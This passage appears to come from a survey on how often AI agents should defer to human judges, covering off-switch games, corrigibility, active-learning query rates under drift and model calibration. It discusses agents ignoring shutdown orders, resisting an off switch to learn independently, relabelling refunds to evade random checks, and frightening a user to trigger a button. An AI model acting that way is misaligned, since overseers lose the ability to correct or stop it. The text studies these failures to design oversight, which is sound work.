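The gain from waiting is never negative. If the average of U is positive, the gain equals the chance that the action is harmful times the average size of the harm when it is. A robot therefore does strictly better by waiting if it thinks U could be either positive or negative, and gains nothing if it is certain of U.

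The table shows how quickly the value falls for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance of harm | Value of asking a perfect judge | Value of asking a judge who errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | −0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | −0.020 |

If asking a question lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01, the agent gains from asking a perfect judge only in the first case. Asking is worthwhile when the standard deviation is above about 0.58.

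An agent can quickly become certain enough to stop asking. Suppose its belief about U starts with a standard deviation of 1, its mean stays at 1, and each answer is as informative as a measurement of U with a standard error of 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 after three answers and 0.25 after fifteen. An agent that values a question only for the decision at hand stops after two answers. Its query rate for that type of ticket then drops to zero, rather than declining gradually like 1/t, and stays there until something makes the agent uncertain again.

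### A judge who errs or knows less

The last column of the table assumes that the judge gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, like the refund clerk in the earlier example. If V is the value of asking a perfect judge and e is the error rate, the value of asking becomes (1 − 2e)V − e × E[U], as long as E[U] is positive. The second term is roughly what the agent loses when the judge blocks good actions, and it doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more certain. Even if asking has no other downside, it is worthwhile only if the judge errs less than about 7% of the time when the standard deviation is 1, and less than 0.4% when it is 0.5. If each question also subtracts 0.01 from the value, a 2% error rate raises the standard deviation below which the agent stops asking from 0.58 to about 0.75, so the agent stops while it is less certain.

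People usually make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a person whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope measures how much the chance of approval rises as U rises, so the first term is the value of the information in the person's answer. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. As σ² goes to zero, only the second term remains, so a robot that is certain should never wait for a person who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model of human error.

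An agent that grows certain is sometimes right to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a car that wrongly rated an adult passenger's judgement as no better than a toddler's would deny the adult an off switch for the same reason.

An agent may also have good reason to bypass a person who never errs but lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. Running old code on the old system is worth 3, and new code on the new system is worth 5. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), but new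 code on the old system crashes the computer (−5). If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant knows everything the user knows, never asking can be optimal. An agent that learns everything its clerk knows ends up in this position. They also found cases where giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less, so better-informed supervisors don't necessarily solve the problem.

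### When the agent's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step. The robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the person cares about, then does whatever looks best under that estimate. Its *obedience* is the probability that it follows the order. Obedience differs from a query rate because the orders come whether or not the robot asks, but both fall for the same reason.

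With a correct model of the person, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run it follows an order only if the order is the best action. Requiring obedience therefore leads to worse results, and the loss is greatest when the person gives poor orders.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong list of the features that matter to the person. With irrelevant features added, it was more obedient than with the right list and still did better than a robot that always obeys. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. Suppose the refund agent's model includes only the price and the days since purchase, and the clerk approves a day-40 claim because the customer was in hospital. The agent can't represent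 that reason, so the approval looks like a mistake.

They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. A robot with an adequate list of features should have followed nearly all of them. If the robot falls short of that, it obeys permanently. In simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and no worse when none were. This fallback is useful because it depends on how well the model fits, not on how confident the robot is.

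*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case that passes such a test anyway. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In this case, the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person keeps choosing the good one, and the robot predicts every choice correctly. After the test, the robot keeps taking the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders.

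In Carey's main example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. If that happens, the risky action looks best to the system in either case. An order can only tell the system which case it is in, so no order changes its choice, not even an order to shut down. Overall, the error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is larger than the maximum possible gain of 2.

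Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. If the agent starts by giving the truth a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more general objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*. The agent defers because the person has information it needs. If it can get that information another way, it does better to avoid being switched off, learn what it can, and then act on it.

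Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, describes an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush for the off switch, so it rules out blue. If it then guesses between the other two, it will be right half the time, so letting people take over is better if they would achieve more than half of what the AI could. But the AI can also resist, find out which of the two is right, and achieve nearly everything it could. People actually want none of the three, but the AI can't learn this because it considers no other possibilities.

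Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a similar limitation. In their game, the person is the only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. An AI doesn't have to be powerful or hostile to rely on other sources. A refund agent that can read ten years of the clerk's decisions may settle all its doubts without asking any questions, even if the old tickets leave out something important.

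Russell replied that the AI should never become certain of something false unless its designers gave the truth zero probability at the start. He added that if the prior excludes the truth but includes something close enough to get people 99.9% of what they could have had, they are still probably much better off than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop deferring without being certain. It only needs to expect that further evidence isn't worth collecting, and it can foresee reaching that point. He thinks any learning rule that anyone can currently write down would by then have settled on something far from what people want. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement comes down to whether the AI can end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

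Small errors of this kind seem hard to avoid. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learner can be sure of recovering a person's goals exactly only if it correctly models how actions change the world and how the person discounts the future. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that people may not have a single consistent utility function, and an agent that is unsure which function is right has still assumed that there is one. Near misses may be harmless, as Russell argues, but the missing features in Milli and colleagues' simulations were enough to make obedience the better policy. Yudkowsky's narrower point, that uncertainty within a model gives no protection against errors in the model, therefore applies even to a refund agent. His claim that the result would be catastrophic depends on much stronger assumptions about how powerful the AI is and how wrong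 its goals are.

### Is a confident agent right to ask less?

One reply is that an agent should ask less often as it learns more. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would do better to ask only when it has genuine doubts, provided its uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that things it considers 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

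This is correct if the agent's belief is right. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the action is harmful about once in 32,000 cases, so a question that lowers the payoff by 0.01 isn't worth asking. But if the values of such actions actually have a standard deviation of 1, 16% of them are harmful, and each question the agent skips would have been worth 0.083, about eight times what asking takes away. The agent estimates the value of a question as 0.000002 in both situations, so its certainty is no evidence about which one it is in.

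Random checks can tell the two situations apart. If the true standard deviation is 1, there is a 97% chance that a perfect judge blocks at least one of twenty randomly chosen actions, compared with less than one in a thousand if the agent's belief is right. But the agent wouldn't choose to run these checks, because it values each at 0.000002.

A designer could try to fix this by making the agent doubt its own calibration. If it starts with a 50% probability that the true standard deviation is 1, it will ask at first. But after twelve answers without a correction, that probability falls to about 11%, and a question is again worth less than 0.01. This is reasonable unless the target shifts, which would make the agent wrong without making it doubt its calibration again.

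### Floors that don't depend on doubt

A minimum rate of deferral therefore has to come from something that still applies when the agent has no doubts. Keeping the agent artificially unsure is a poor substitute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

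The simplest alternative is a fixed rule that the system must obey shutdown orders whatever it calculates. In Carey's example, the person can then get an average of 0.9 instead of a loss. The rule fails if the faulty system can avoid situations in which the person can give the order. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't fix this. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only equals what the system expects from continuing, a tiny gain from avoiding the shutdown button is enough to make the system avoid it. Carey recommends a small module that can override everything else and is simple enough to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

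In the shop, this would be a payment system that enforces the one-in-fifty random check by holding each selected refund until the clerk decides. An agent that is certain and maximises its own estimate of U would count each check as a loss of about 0.03, from the clerk's errors and the fee. The loss averages only 0.0006 per ticket, but it still gives the agent a reason to record a refund as store credit if the rule doesn't cover store credit. So the agent shouldn't control the random draw or the labels that determine which payments are included in it.

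Other proposals change what the agent values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities, including a test of whether its off switch still works, and proves that these make it accept correction in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this scheme as lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for a loss on a higher one, and notes that the scheme doesn't need uncertainty about preferences. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls for both uncertainty and a lexicographic ranking. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it.

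These values are hard to specify. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes an agent that has one goal until someone presses a button and another goal afterwards. If the second goal is easier to satisfy, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, for example by frightening the user. If the first is easier, it has a reason to stop the button from being pressed. Scaling the two goals to be equally attractive works only until the agent's prospects of satisfying them change.

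Companies can also try to train the value in. Anthropic asks its Claude models to prioritise not undermining human oversight, even over their own ethical judgement, because current models may have mistaken beliefs. The instruction applies even when the model is confident in its reasoning, as any minimum rate of asking for help would have to. But *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* warns that a model may learn behaviour that only resembles accepting correction and breaks down as the model becomes more capable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a more hopeful argument from the researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference in training could make it a stable trait.

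Even a model that has fully learned this value might rarely ask for help. It can leave its off switch alone, obey every correction and still handle a million refunds without consulting the clerk, so the shop would also need a rule about how many tickets the clerk sees.

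## How many questions are needed when the right answer keeps changing

Most proofs for decaying designs assume a clerk whose rule never changes. Under that assumption, an agent that picks its questions well needs very few. *Active learning* is the branch of learning theory that studies learners that choose which cases a person labels, and *label complexity* is the number of labels such a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

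### Finding a price limit by bisection

Suppose the clerk lets customers keep a damaged item if it cost less than a certain amount, and asks for it back otherwise. Prices range evenly from €0 to €100. The agent has to learn this limit and be wrong on at most a share ε of tickets, say 0.1%, so it must find the limit to within 10 cents. It can ask about an item at €50, then one at €25 or €75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range this way. Ten answers bring the range below 10 cents. An agent that gets labels for random tickets needs some to fall just above and just below the limit, which takes on the order of 1,000 labels. The halving method, called bisection, needs about log(1/ε) labels, while random labelling needs about 1/ε. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes this gap as an exponential speedup.

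The refund agent can't usually invent tickets, but it can avoid nearly as many questions by choosing which of the arriving tickets to ask about. It asks only when the item's price falls between the highest price known to let the customer keep the item and the lowest price known to require a return. After t tickets, this gap contains on average about 2/t of all prices. The query rate therefore falls as it does under the 1/t schedule, and with a limit near €50 the agent asks roughly 27 questions in its first million tickets.

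### What makes a rule easy or hard to find

The gap between those two prices is a *region of disagreement*, the set of cases for which at least two rules that fit the answers so far give different results. The total number of questions depends on how quickly this region shrinks, which in turn depends on two properties of the problem.

One is the VC dimension d from the earlier discussion of mentors, which is roughly the number of adjustable settings in a rule. The price limit has d = 1, and a rule that weighs ten features of a ticket has d of about 10. The other is the *disagreement coefficient* θ, which depends on the rules that differ from the true one on at most a share r of cases. θ is the largest ratio, over all r above the target accuracy, of the share of cases on which those rules do not all agree to r. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes it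 as a measure of how much of the space is still ambiguous among rules with error at most r, relative to r. For the price limit, the rules within r of the truth have limits up to r away on either side, so they do not all agree on a share 2r of cases, and θ = 2.

*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows that if the answers contain no errors, the region halves about every θd labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about θd·log(1/ε) labels.

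θ can also be very large. Suppose the clerk might refuse claims in one narrow band of prices because of past fraud, but in fact no such band exists. A sufficiently narrow band could sit anywhere, so the region of disagreement covers every price, however small r is. θ then takes its maximum value of 1/ε, and choosing the questions saves almost nothing. According to Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, most classes of rules that interest theorists behave like this in the worst case, though restrictions on how the cases are distributed can help. θ measures how well one family of algorithms does, though, and those algorithms are inefficient on some problems, as Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, point out.

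An agent that guesses there is no band is right from the first ticket, but it needs about 1/ε labels to confirm this. *Activized Learning* (2011) makes the general point that learning a rule can take far fewer labels than verifying that it has been learned. A shop that wants to know when the agent may stop asking needs enough labels for the verification.

### A clerk who makes mistakes

Plain bisection fails if the clerk sometimes gives a wrong answer, because one error permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule, measured against the clerk's answers. This rate may be above zero because the clerk makes mistakes or because no rule in the class fits exactly. The agent then aims for an error rate of at most ν + ε, and the number of labels it needs increases by a term of order dν²/ε².

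This term comes from comparing rules that are nearly equally good. Two rules close to the best one disagree on at most about 2ν of the tickets. If one rule's overall error is lower by ε, the clerk's answers on those tickets agree with it more often, but only by a margin of about ε/ν. Telling a coin with a bias of p from a fair one takes about 1/p² tosses, so the agent needs about (ν/ε)² labels. With ν = 2% and ε = 0.1%, that is 400 labels for the price limit, compared with ten for bisection, and halving ε quadruples the number. Random labelling needs about ν/ε², or 20,000 labels. Older bounds, such as the one in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023), multiply the ν²/ε² term by a power of θ, which can cancel the saving. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removes that factor and proves that choosing the questions reduces the main term for every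 class of rules, by a factor proportional to ν.

An agent with a noisy clerk may still stop asking, because a fixed target and a fixed ε require only a finite number of questions. But an agent that wants to keep improving has to keep asking. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) studies an agent that stays about as accurate as a learner with a label for every ticket. For each new ticket, it compares the best rule so far with the best rule that gives the opposite answer, and the further apart their records are, the less likely it is to ask. Its query rate is at most 2θν, or 8% for θ = 2 and ν = 2%, plus terms that go to zero. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that, in the worst case, the agent can't avoid asking a number of questions proportional to ν times the number of tickets. So its rate of asking can have a permanent minimum even if nothing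 in the shop ever changes.

Without noise, a falling rate of questions is both permissible and a good policy. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, looked for the schedule with the lowest total penalty for learning a fixed linear rule, where each mistake adds 1 to the penalty and each question adds some amount below one half. A learner that looks only one step ahead should ask about cases within a shrinking distance of its current boundary. The best schedule they found for the whole run also asks only near the boundary, but asks more at the start, because early answers are useful for longer.

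### When the limit moves

Now suppose the shop gradually raises the price limit to keep up with inflation. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) let the right rule change at every ticket, as long as consecutive rules disagree on at most a share Δ of cases. With Δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit can move by up to a hundredth of a cent per ticket. At 1,000 tickets a day, that is up to 10 cents a day, or €36.50 a year. The mix of tickets stays the same, so this is pure target shift. They also fix the whole sequence of rules in advance, so their setting doesn't cover a clerk whose answers change because the agent seldom asks.

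An agent that asks only in its region of disagreement can miss this drift, just as it would miss the change to day-40 claims. Suppose it has narrowed the limit to between €45.00 and €45.05, and the limit then rises to €50. Under every rule it still considers possible, a €48 item must be returned, so it doesn't ask about one. No answer about an item inside the 5-cent gap can move its estimate above €45.05.

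The remedy is to make the agent forget. If it learns from the last m tickets, the rule may have changed by as much as Δm over that time, so a long window contains stale answers. A short window contains too few answers, which leaves an error of about d/m. These two errors are equal when m = √(d/Δ), and each is then √(dΔ). Hanneke and colleagues therefore cut the stream into batches of about √(d/Δ) tickets. In each batch, the agent does the following:

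1. It starts with every rule in the class as a candidate, whatever it learned before.
2. It works through the tickets in phases, each about twice as long as the last.
3. It decides each ticket by the candidate with the best record in the previous phase, and asks for the label whenever any two candidates disagree.
4. After each phase, it drops the candidates that made too many more mistakes than the best one. The margin leaves room for the mistakes that drift causes, so the rule that was correct at the start of the batch very probably survives.

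The query rate starts each batch at 100%, falls as the candidates come to agree, and returns to 100% when the next batch begins. Ignoring logarithms, the agent asks for about θd labels in each batch of √(d/Δ) tickets, so its average query rate is θ√(dΔ). Over T tickets, it makes on the order of √(dΔ)·T mistakes and asks θ√(dΔ)·T questions. Both totals are linear in T, so over many batches neither the error rate nor the query rate goes to zero.

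With d = 10 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, a batch lasts about 3,200 tickets, and the agent would ask for help on about √(dΔ) ≈ 0.3% of its tickets, ignoring θ, constants and logarithms. But the logarithms alone change this figure a lot, as the table shows for d = 10. The table's last column comes from a second algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues, for linear rules and cases spread evenly over a sphere. That algorithm's bound doesn't contain θ.

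| Drift per ticket, Δ | Batch length | √(dΔ) | General bound with logarithms, before θ and constants | Linear rules with logarithms, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,200 | 0.3% | 59% | 12% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 32,000 | 0.03% | 11% | 2% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 320,000 | 0.003% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.2 million | 0.0003% | 0.24% | 0.04% |

At Δ = 10⁻⁶ and θ = 2, the general bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The 0.3% figure shows how the rate scales (a hundred times more drift means ten times more questions), but a shop shouldn't use it to plan how many questions to expect.

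### Which bounds are necessary

The bound on mistakes is close to the best possible. Hanneke and colleagues cite a 1994 result by David Helmbold and Philip Long that, for linear rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below about √(dΔ)/7.4 (0.04% in the example), even with a label for every ticket.

Noise in the labels raises the lowest achievable excess error. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that this error grows as √(dΔ) if the labels fit some rule exactly, but as the cube root of dΔ if the noise can take any form. In the example, those errors are 0.3% and 2.2%. Under a milder kind of noise, where each label is wrong at random with a probability below some fixed bound under one half, the square root is achievable in principle. But they give strong evidence that any algorithm fast enough to run has an excess error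 that scales with the cube root of Δ. Their learner also sees every label, so these results don't establish how often an agent has to ask.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that θ√(dΔ)·T questions are enough, up to constants and logarithms, but they don't prove that fewer would fail. A short argument, which is a sketch rather than a published theorem, shows that some minimum is necessary.

Suppose the agent gets no label for g tickets and learns nothing else about the rule. The price limit may have risen or fallen by gΔ, and the agent has the same information in both cases. Whatever limit it uses, it will be wrong on at least a fraction gΔ of the tickets in one of those cases. To keep its error below ε, it can't let more than about ε/Δ tickets pass without a label, so its query rate must be at least about Δ/ε. With Δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1%, that is one question per 10,000 tickets.

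For a single price limit, about twice that rate is enough. If the agent asks once every g tickets about an item in the middle of its current range, each answer halves the range, and drift then widens it by 2gΔ before the next question. The range settles at 4gΔ just before each question, so a guess in the middle is off by at most 2gΔ. The agent can therefore keep its error within 1% by asking once every 5,000 tickets.

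A more complicated rule requires more questions. Suppose the shop has ten product categories with equally many tickets, each category has its own limit, and any one of the limits may be the one drifting. An answer about shoes doesn't help with lamps, so the agent has to check all ten categories in every stretch of ε/Δ tickets. This raises the necessary rate to about dΔ/ε, or 0.1% for ε = 1%. If the agent aims for the smallest error that drift allows, about √(dΔ), the necessary rate is also about √(dΔ). The batch algorithm's rate is the same apart from θ and the logarithms, so its dependence on Δ looks about right for rules of this kind.

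The sketch assumes the worst kind of drift, a steady trend in one direction. If the limit instead moves up and down at random, it drifts only about √g·Δ in g tickets. The agent could then go 100 million tickets without a question before its error typically reached 1%. The sketch also assumes that the agent learns about changes only from the clerk's answers. If the shop reliably tells the agent about each change, the agent needs to ask fewer questions to keep up.

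### When the rate may still vanish

The rate may go to zero if the drift dies out. Let Δ_t be the largest possible change at ticket t. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the sum of the Δ_t grows more slowly than T, an algorithm exists whose expected number of mistakes also grows more slowly than T. This holds for every class of rules with a finite VC dimension. They prove that the condition is also necessary for a simple class of linear rules and, by extension, for many others.

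Both results concern a learner that sees every label. The necessary condition carries over to an agent that asks less, since having fewer labels can't help. The sufficient condition doesn't carry over automatically, but the batch algorithm is enough in some cases. If Δ_t = 1/t, for example, the designer can lengthen the batches as the drift slows down, and both the query rate and the error rate go to zero. The number of questions grows as θ√(dT), which for d = 10 is about 3,000 times θ in the first million tickets, ignoring constants and logarithms.

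Research on online optimisation, where a learner adjusts numerical settings and gets feedback in every round, leads to a similar condition. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) reports that, for general convex losses, the best possible regret against a moving benchmark over T rounds is of order √(T(1 + P_T)), where P_T is the total distance the benchmark moves. Regret per round approaches zero if P_T grows more slowly than T, but levels off at about √Δ if the benchmark moves by a constant Δ each round.

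To use any of this, the designer has to know that the drift is dying out. Hanneke and colleagues have a method that needs no advance knowledge of the drift, because it extends its window into the past as long as some rule fits the answers well. But it uses an answer for every ticket. An agent that has almost stopped asking has few recent answers to fit, so it could easily miss drift that has started again.

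The right answer can also change suddenly, as when the shop rewrites its policy overnight and Δ_t = 1 for a single ticket. With the algorithm for linear rules, K such jumps add at most about K√(d/Δ) mistakes, ignoring logarithms, and no extra questions. The agent starts afresh with each batch, on a fixed schedule, so each jump does harm for only about one batch. For d = 10 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, one jump can cause about 3,200 mistakes, as many as gradual drift causes in a million tickets. If the designer expects slower drift and sets Δ to 10⁻⁸, the batches are ten times as long and a jump can cause 32,000 mistakes. A designer who expects no drift would use one endless batch, and the agent might never recover from a jump.

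A second sketch shows how often an agent has to ask if jumps are the only changes. Suppose one answer after a jump is enough to reveal the new rule, and every decision until then is wrong. At a query rate of q, each jump causes about 1/q mistakes. Over T tickets with K jumps, the agent therefore asks about qT questions and makes about K/q mistakes. These totals are equal when q = √(K/T). With ten jumps in a million tickets, q is about 0.3%, and the agent asks about 3,200 questions and makes about 3,200 mistakes. If jumps become rarer over time, so that K/T goes to zero, both the query rate and the error rate can go to zero. But if the shop keeps rewriting its policy every 100,000 tickets indefinitely, an agent whose query rate goes to zero will eventually go through whole policies without asking a question.

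## Noticing errors after deployment

The estimates above assume that one answer after a change is enough to correct the agent. In a shop, somebody first has to see a wrong decision, either because the agent asks the clerk about the ticket or because a random check happens to pick it.

If the agent tends to be less sure when it is wrong, its own questions find errors with less review than random checks do. Suppose it would get 200 of 10,000 tickets wrong. It asks about the 500 it is least sure of, which include 120 of the errors, so the clerk corrects about one error for every four tickets reviewed. The other 80 errors are among the 9,500 tickets the agent was confident about. Randomly checking 2% of those, or 190 tickets, would find 1.6 errors on average. The random check finds far fewer errors per ticket, but it is the only evidence the shop gets about those 80.

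An agent's uncertainty estimate comes from the same training as its decisions. If that training left something out, the omission may affect both, leaving the agent confident in a wrong decision.

### Asking too late in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a demonstration in which the coin is always at the far right during training and is then moved elsewhere. The agent runs past the coin to the right-hand wall, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had always earned the same reward in training, and it learned to reach the end. This is input shift, since the right answer hasn't changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere, but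 designers can apply this simple fix only if they already know about the fault.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave such an agent a mentor, a second program trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, the mentor chose the agent's next move. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help.

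Five of the methods used the agent's probabilities for its possible moves. For example, the agent asked for help when its most likely move had a low probability, or when the probabilities were spread over many moves. Two more used an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of the screen. Deep-SVDD draws the smallest possible sphere around the situations seen in training and flags anything far from its centre.

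Every method beat having no mentor, even when the agent asked very rarely. But with the first five methods, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in an unusual place, the only difference from training. Asking at random moments did better than all five and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The program given the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This is probably because the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The refund agent similarly had no way to represent a hospital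 stay.

The finding that the triggers failed applies better to a shop than the finding that random asking worked. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because they came early, so the mentor could steer the agent before it missed the coin. But a refund is usually a single decision, and a random check corrects only the ticket being checked.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up from the same group with similar results, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and random asking at a tuned rate beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on the agent's action probabilities outperformed the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19, whereas the anomaly detector had done better in CoinRun. So a trigger's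 success in one environment isn't a safe reason to choose it for another.

Robots show the same weakness. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested methods for deciding when a robot-control model should ask for help. The models' uncertainty was somewhat useful in familiar conditions. In changed conditions, a method that caught most failures also raised many false alarms, and its accuracy was close to chance. A system that does ask may also ask the wrong question. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), models that diagnosed robot failures nearly always asked about the cause they already favoured. For every model and type of failure, they asked about the cause they were least sure of in at most 14% of cases.

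### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Language models can state their confidence as a number, which a designer could use as another trigger. Its usefulness depends on two properties. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. A *ranking score* (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

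AI models' confidence estimates are often much too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding models estimate the chance that a finished piece of work was correct, on 100 software tasks. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, against actual success rates of 35%, 22% and 27%. Across all the ways of asking for an estimate, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. A rule that called in a person only when the estimate was below 70% would have missed those failures. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving a number lowered the share to 45%, from 72% without that instruction.

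More capable models can be just as overconfident on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical conjectures it had at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 that passed an audit, it put its chance of success at 62% on average, but it resolved 10%. Its estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures, with a ranking score of 0.71. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70.

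This difference matters when choosing between letting the query rate decay and setting a floor. If the clerk reads 50 tickets a day regardless, a good ranking is enough to choose them. An agent that asks only when its confidence falls below a fixed level also needs accurate confidence values, because overconfidence lowers its query rate without lowering its error rate.

Even ranking a model's actions by its uncertainty can be a poor way to pick out errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes models that place pieces with a human partner's help. The models' uncertainty separated wrong placements from right ones with ranking scores of only 0.55 to 0.66. A trigger set at the median uncertainty would have caught 57–68% of the wrong placements but also flagged 41–48% of the right ones.

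Good calibration is clearly possible, but a designer can't assume it for a given model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared gap between stated confidence and result. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Someone who guessed every answer and reported their confidence accurately would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

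A change in the type of question can also undo calibration. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to give accurate confidence on mathematics problems, then tested it on other material without further training. Its calibration error was 0.022 on mathematics and 0.025 on hard science questions, so some of the skill transferred well. But the error rose to 0.111 on trivia questions and 0.399 on obscure factual questions. The model answered only about 5% of the obscure questions correctly, so its average stated confidence there must have been around 40%. More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration either. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic problems rose from 0.341 before it reasoned to 0.472 afterwards.

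Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested a kind of shift that most office agents will face. Six leading models answered 41 financial questions, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents mixed into a full archive. The correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy fell for all six models, by 4 to 18 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, and its share of wrong answers rose from 14.8% to 32.5%. Sánchez also reports that the models' stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong, though an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

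Training an agent on the results of its work can improve its calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched how each simulated household task turned out. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. The simulation provided a result for every attempt, but the shop has to use random checks to get results for tickets the agent is confident about, so it can't drop those checks before the agent is well calibrated.

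### How long a random check takes

Faults can also appear long after launch. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* attributes this to models' dependence on the data as it was when they were trained. *Dyport*, a benchmark for programs that propose biomedical hypotheses, fixes the training data at 2015 and tests each program on every year from 2016 to 2022. Every program's performance gradually declined. These tests used historical data rather than records of live systems, but a live system that nobody retrains faces the same growing gap between its training data and current data.

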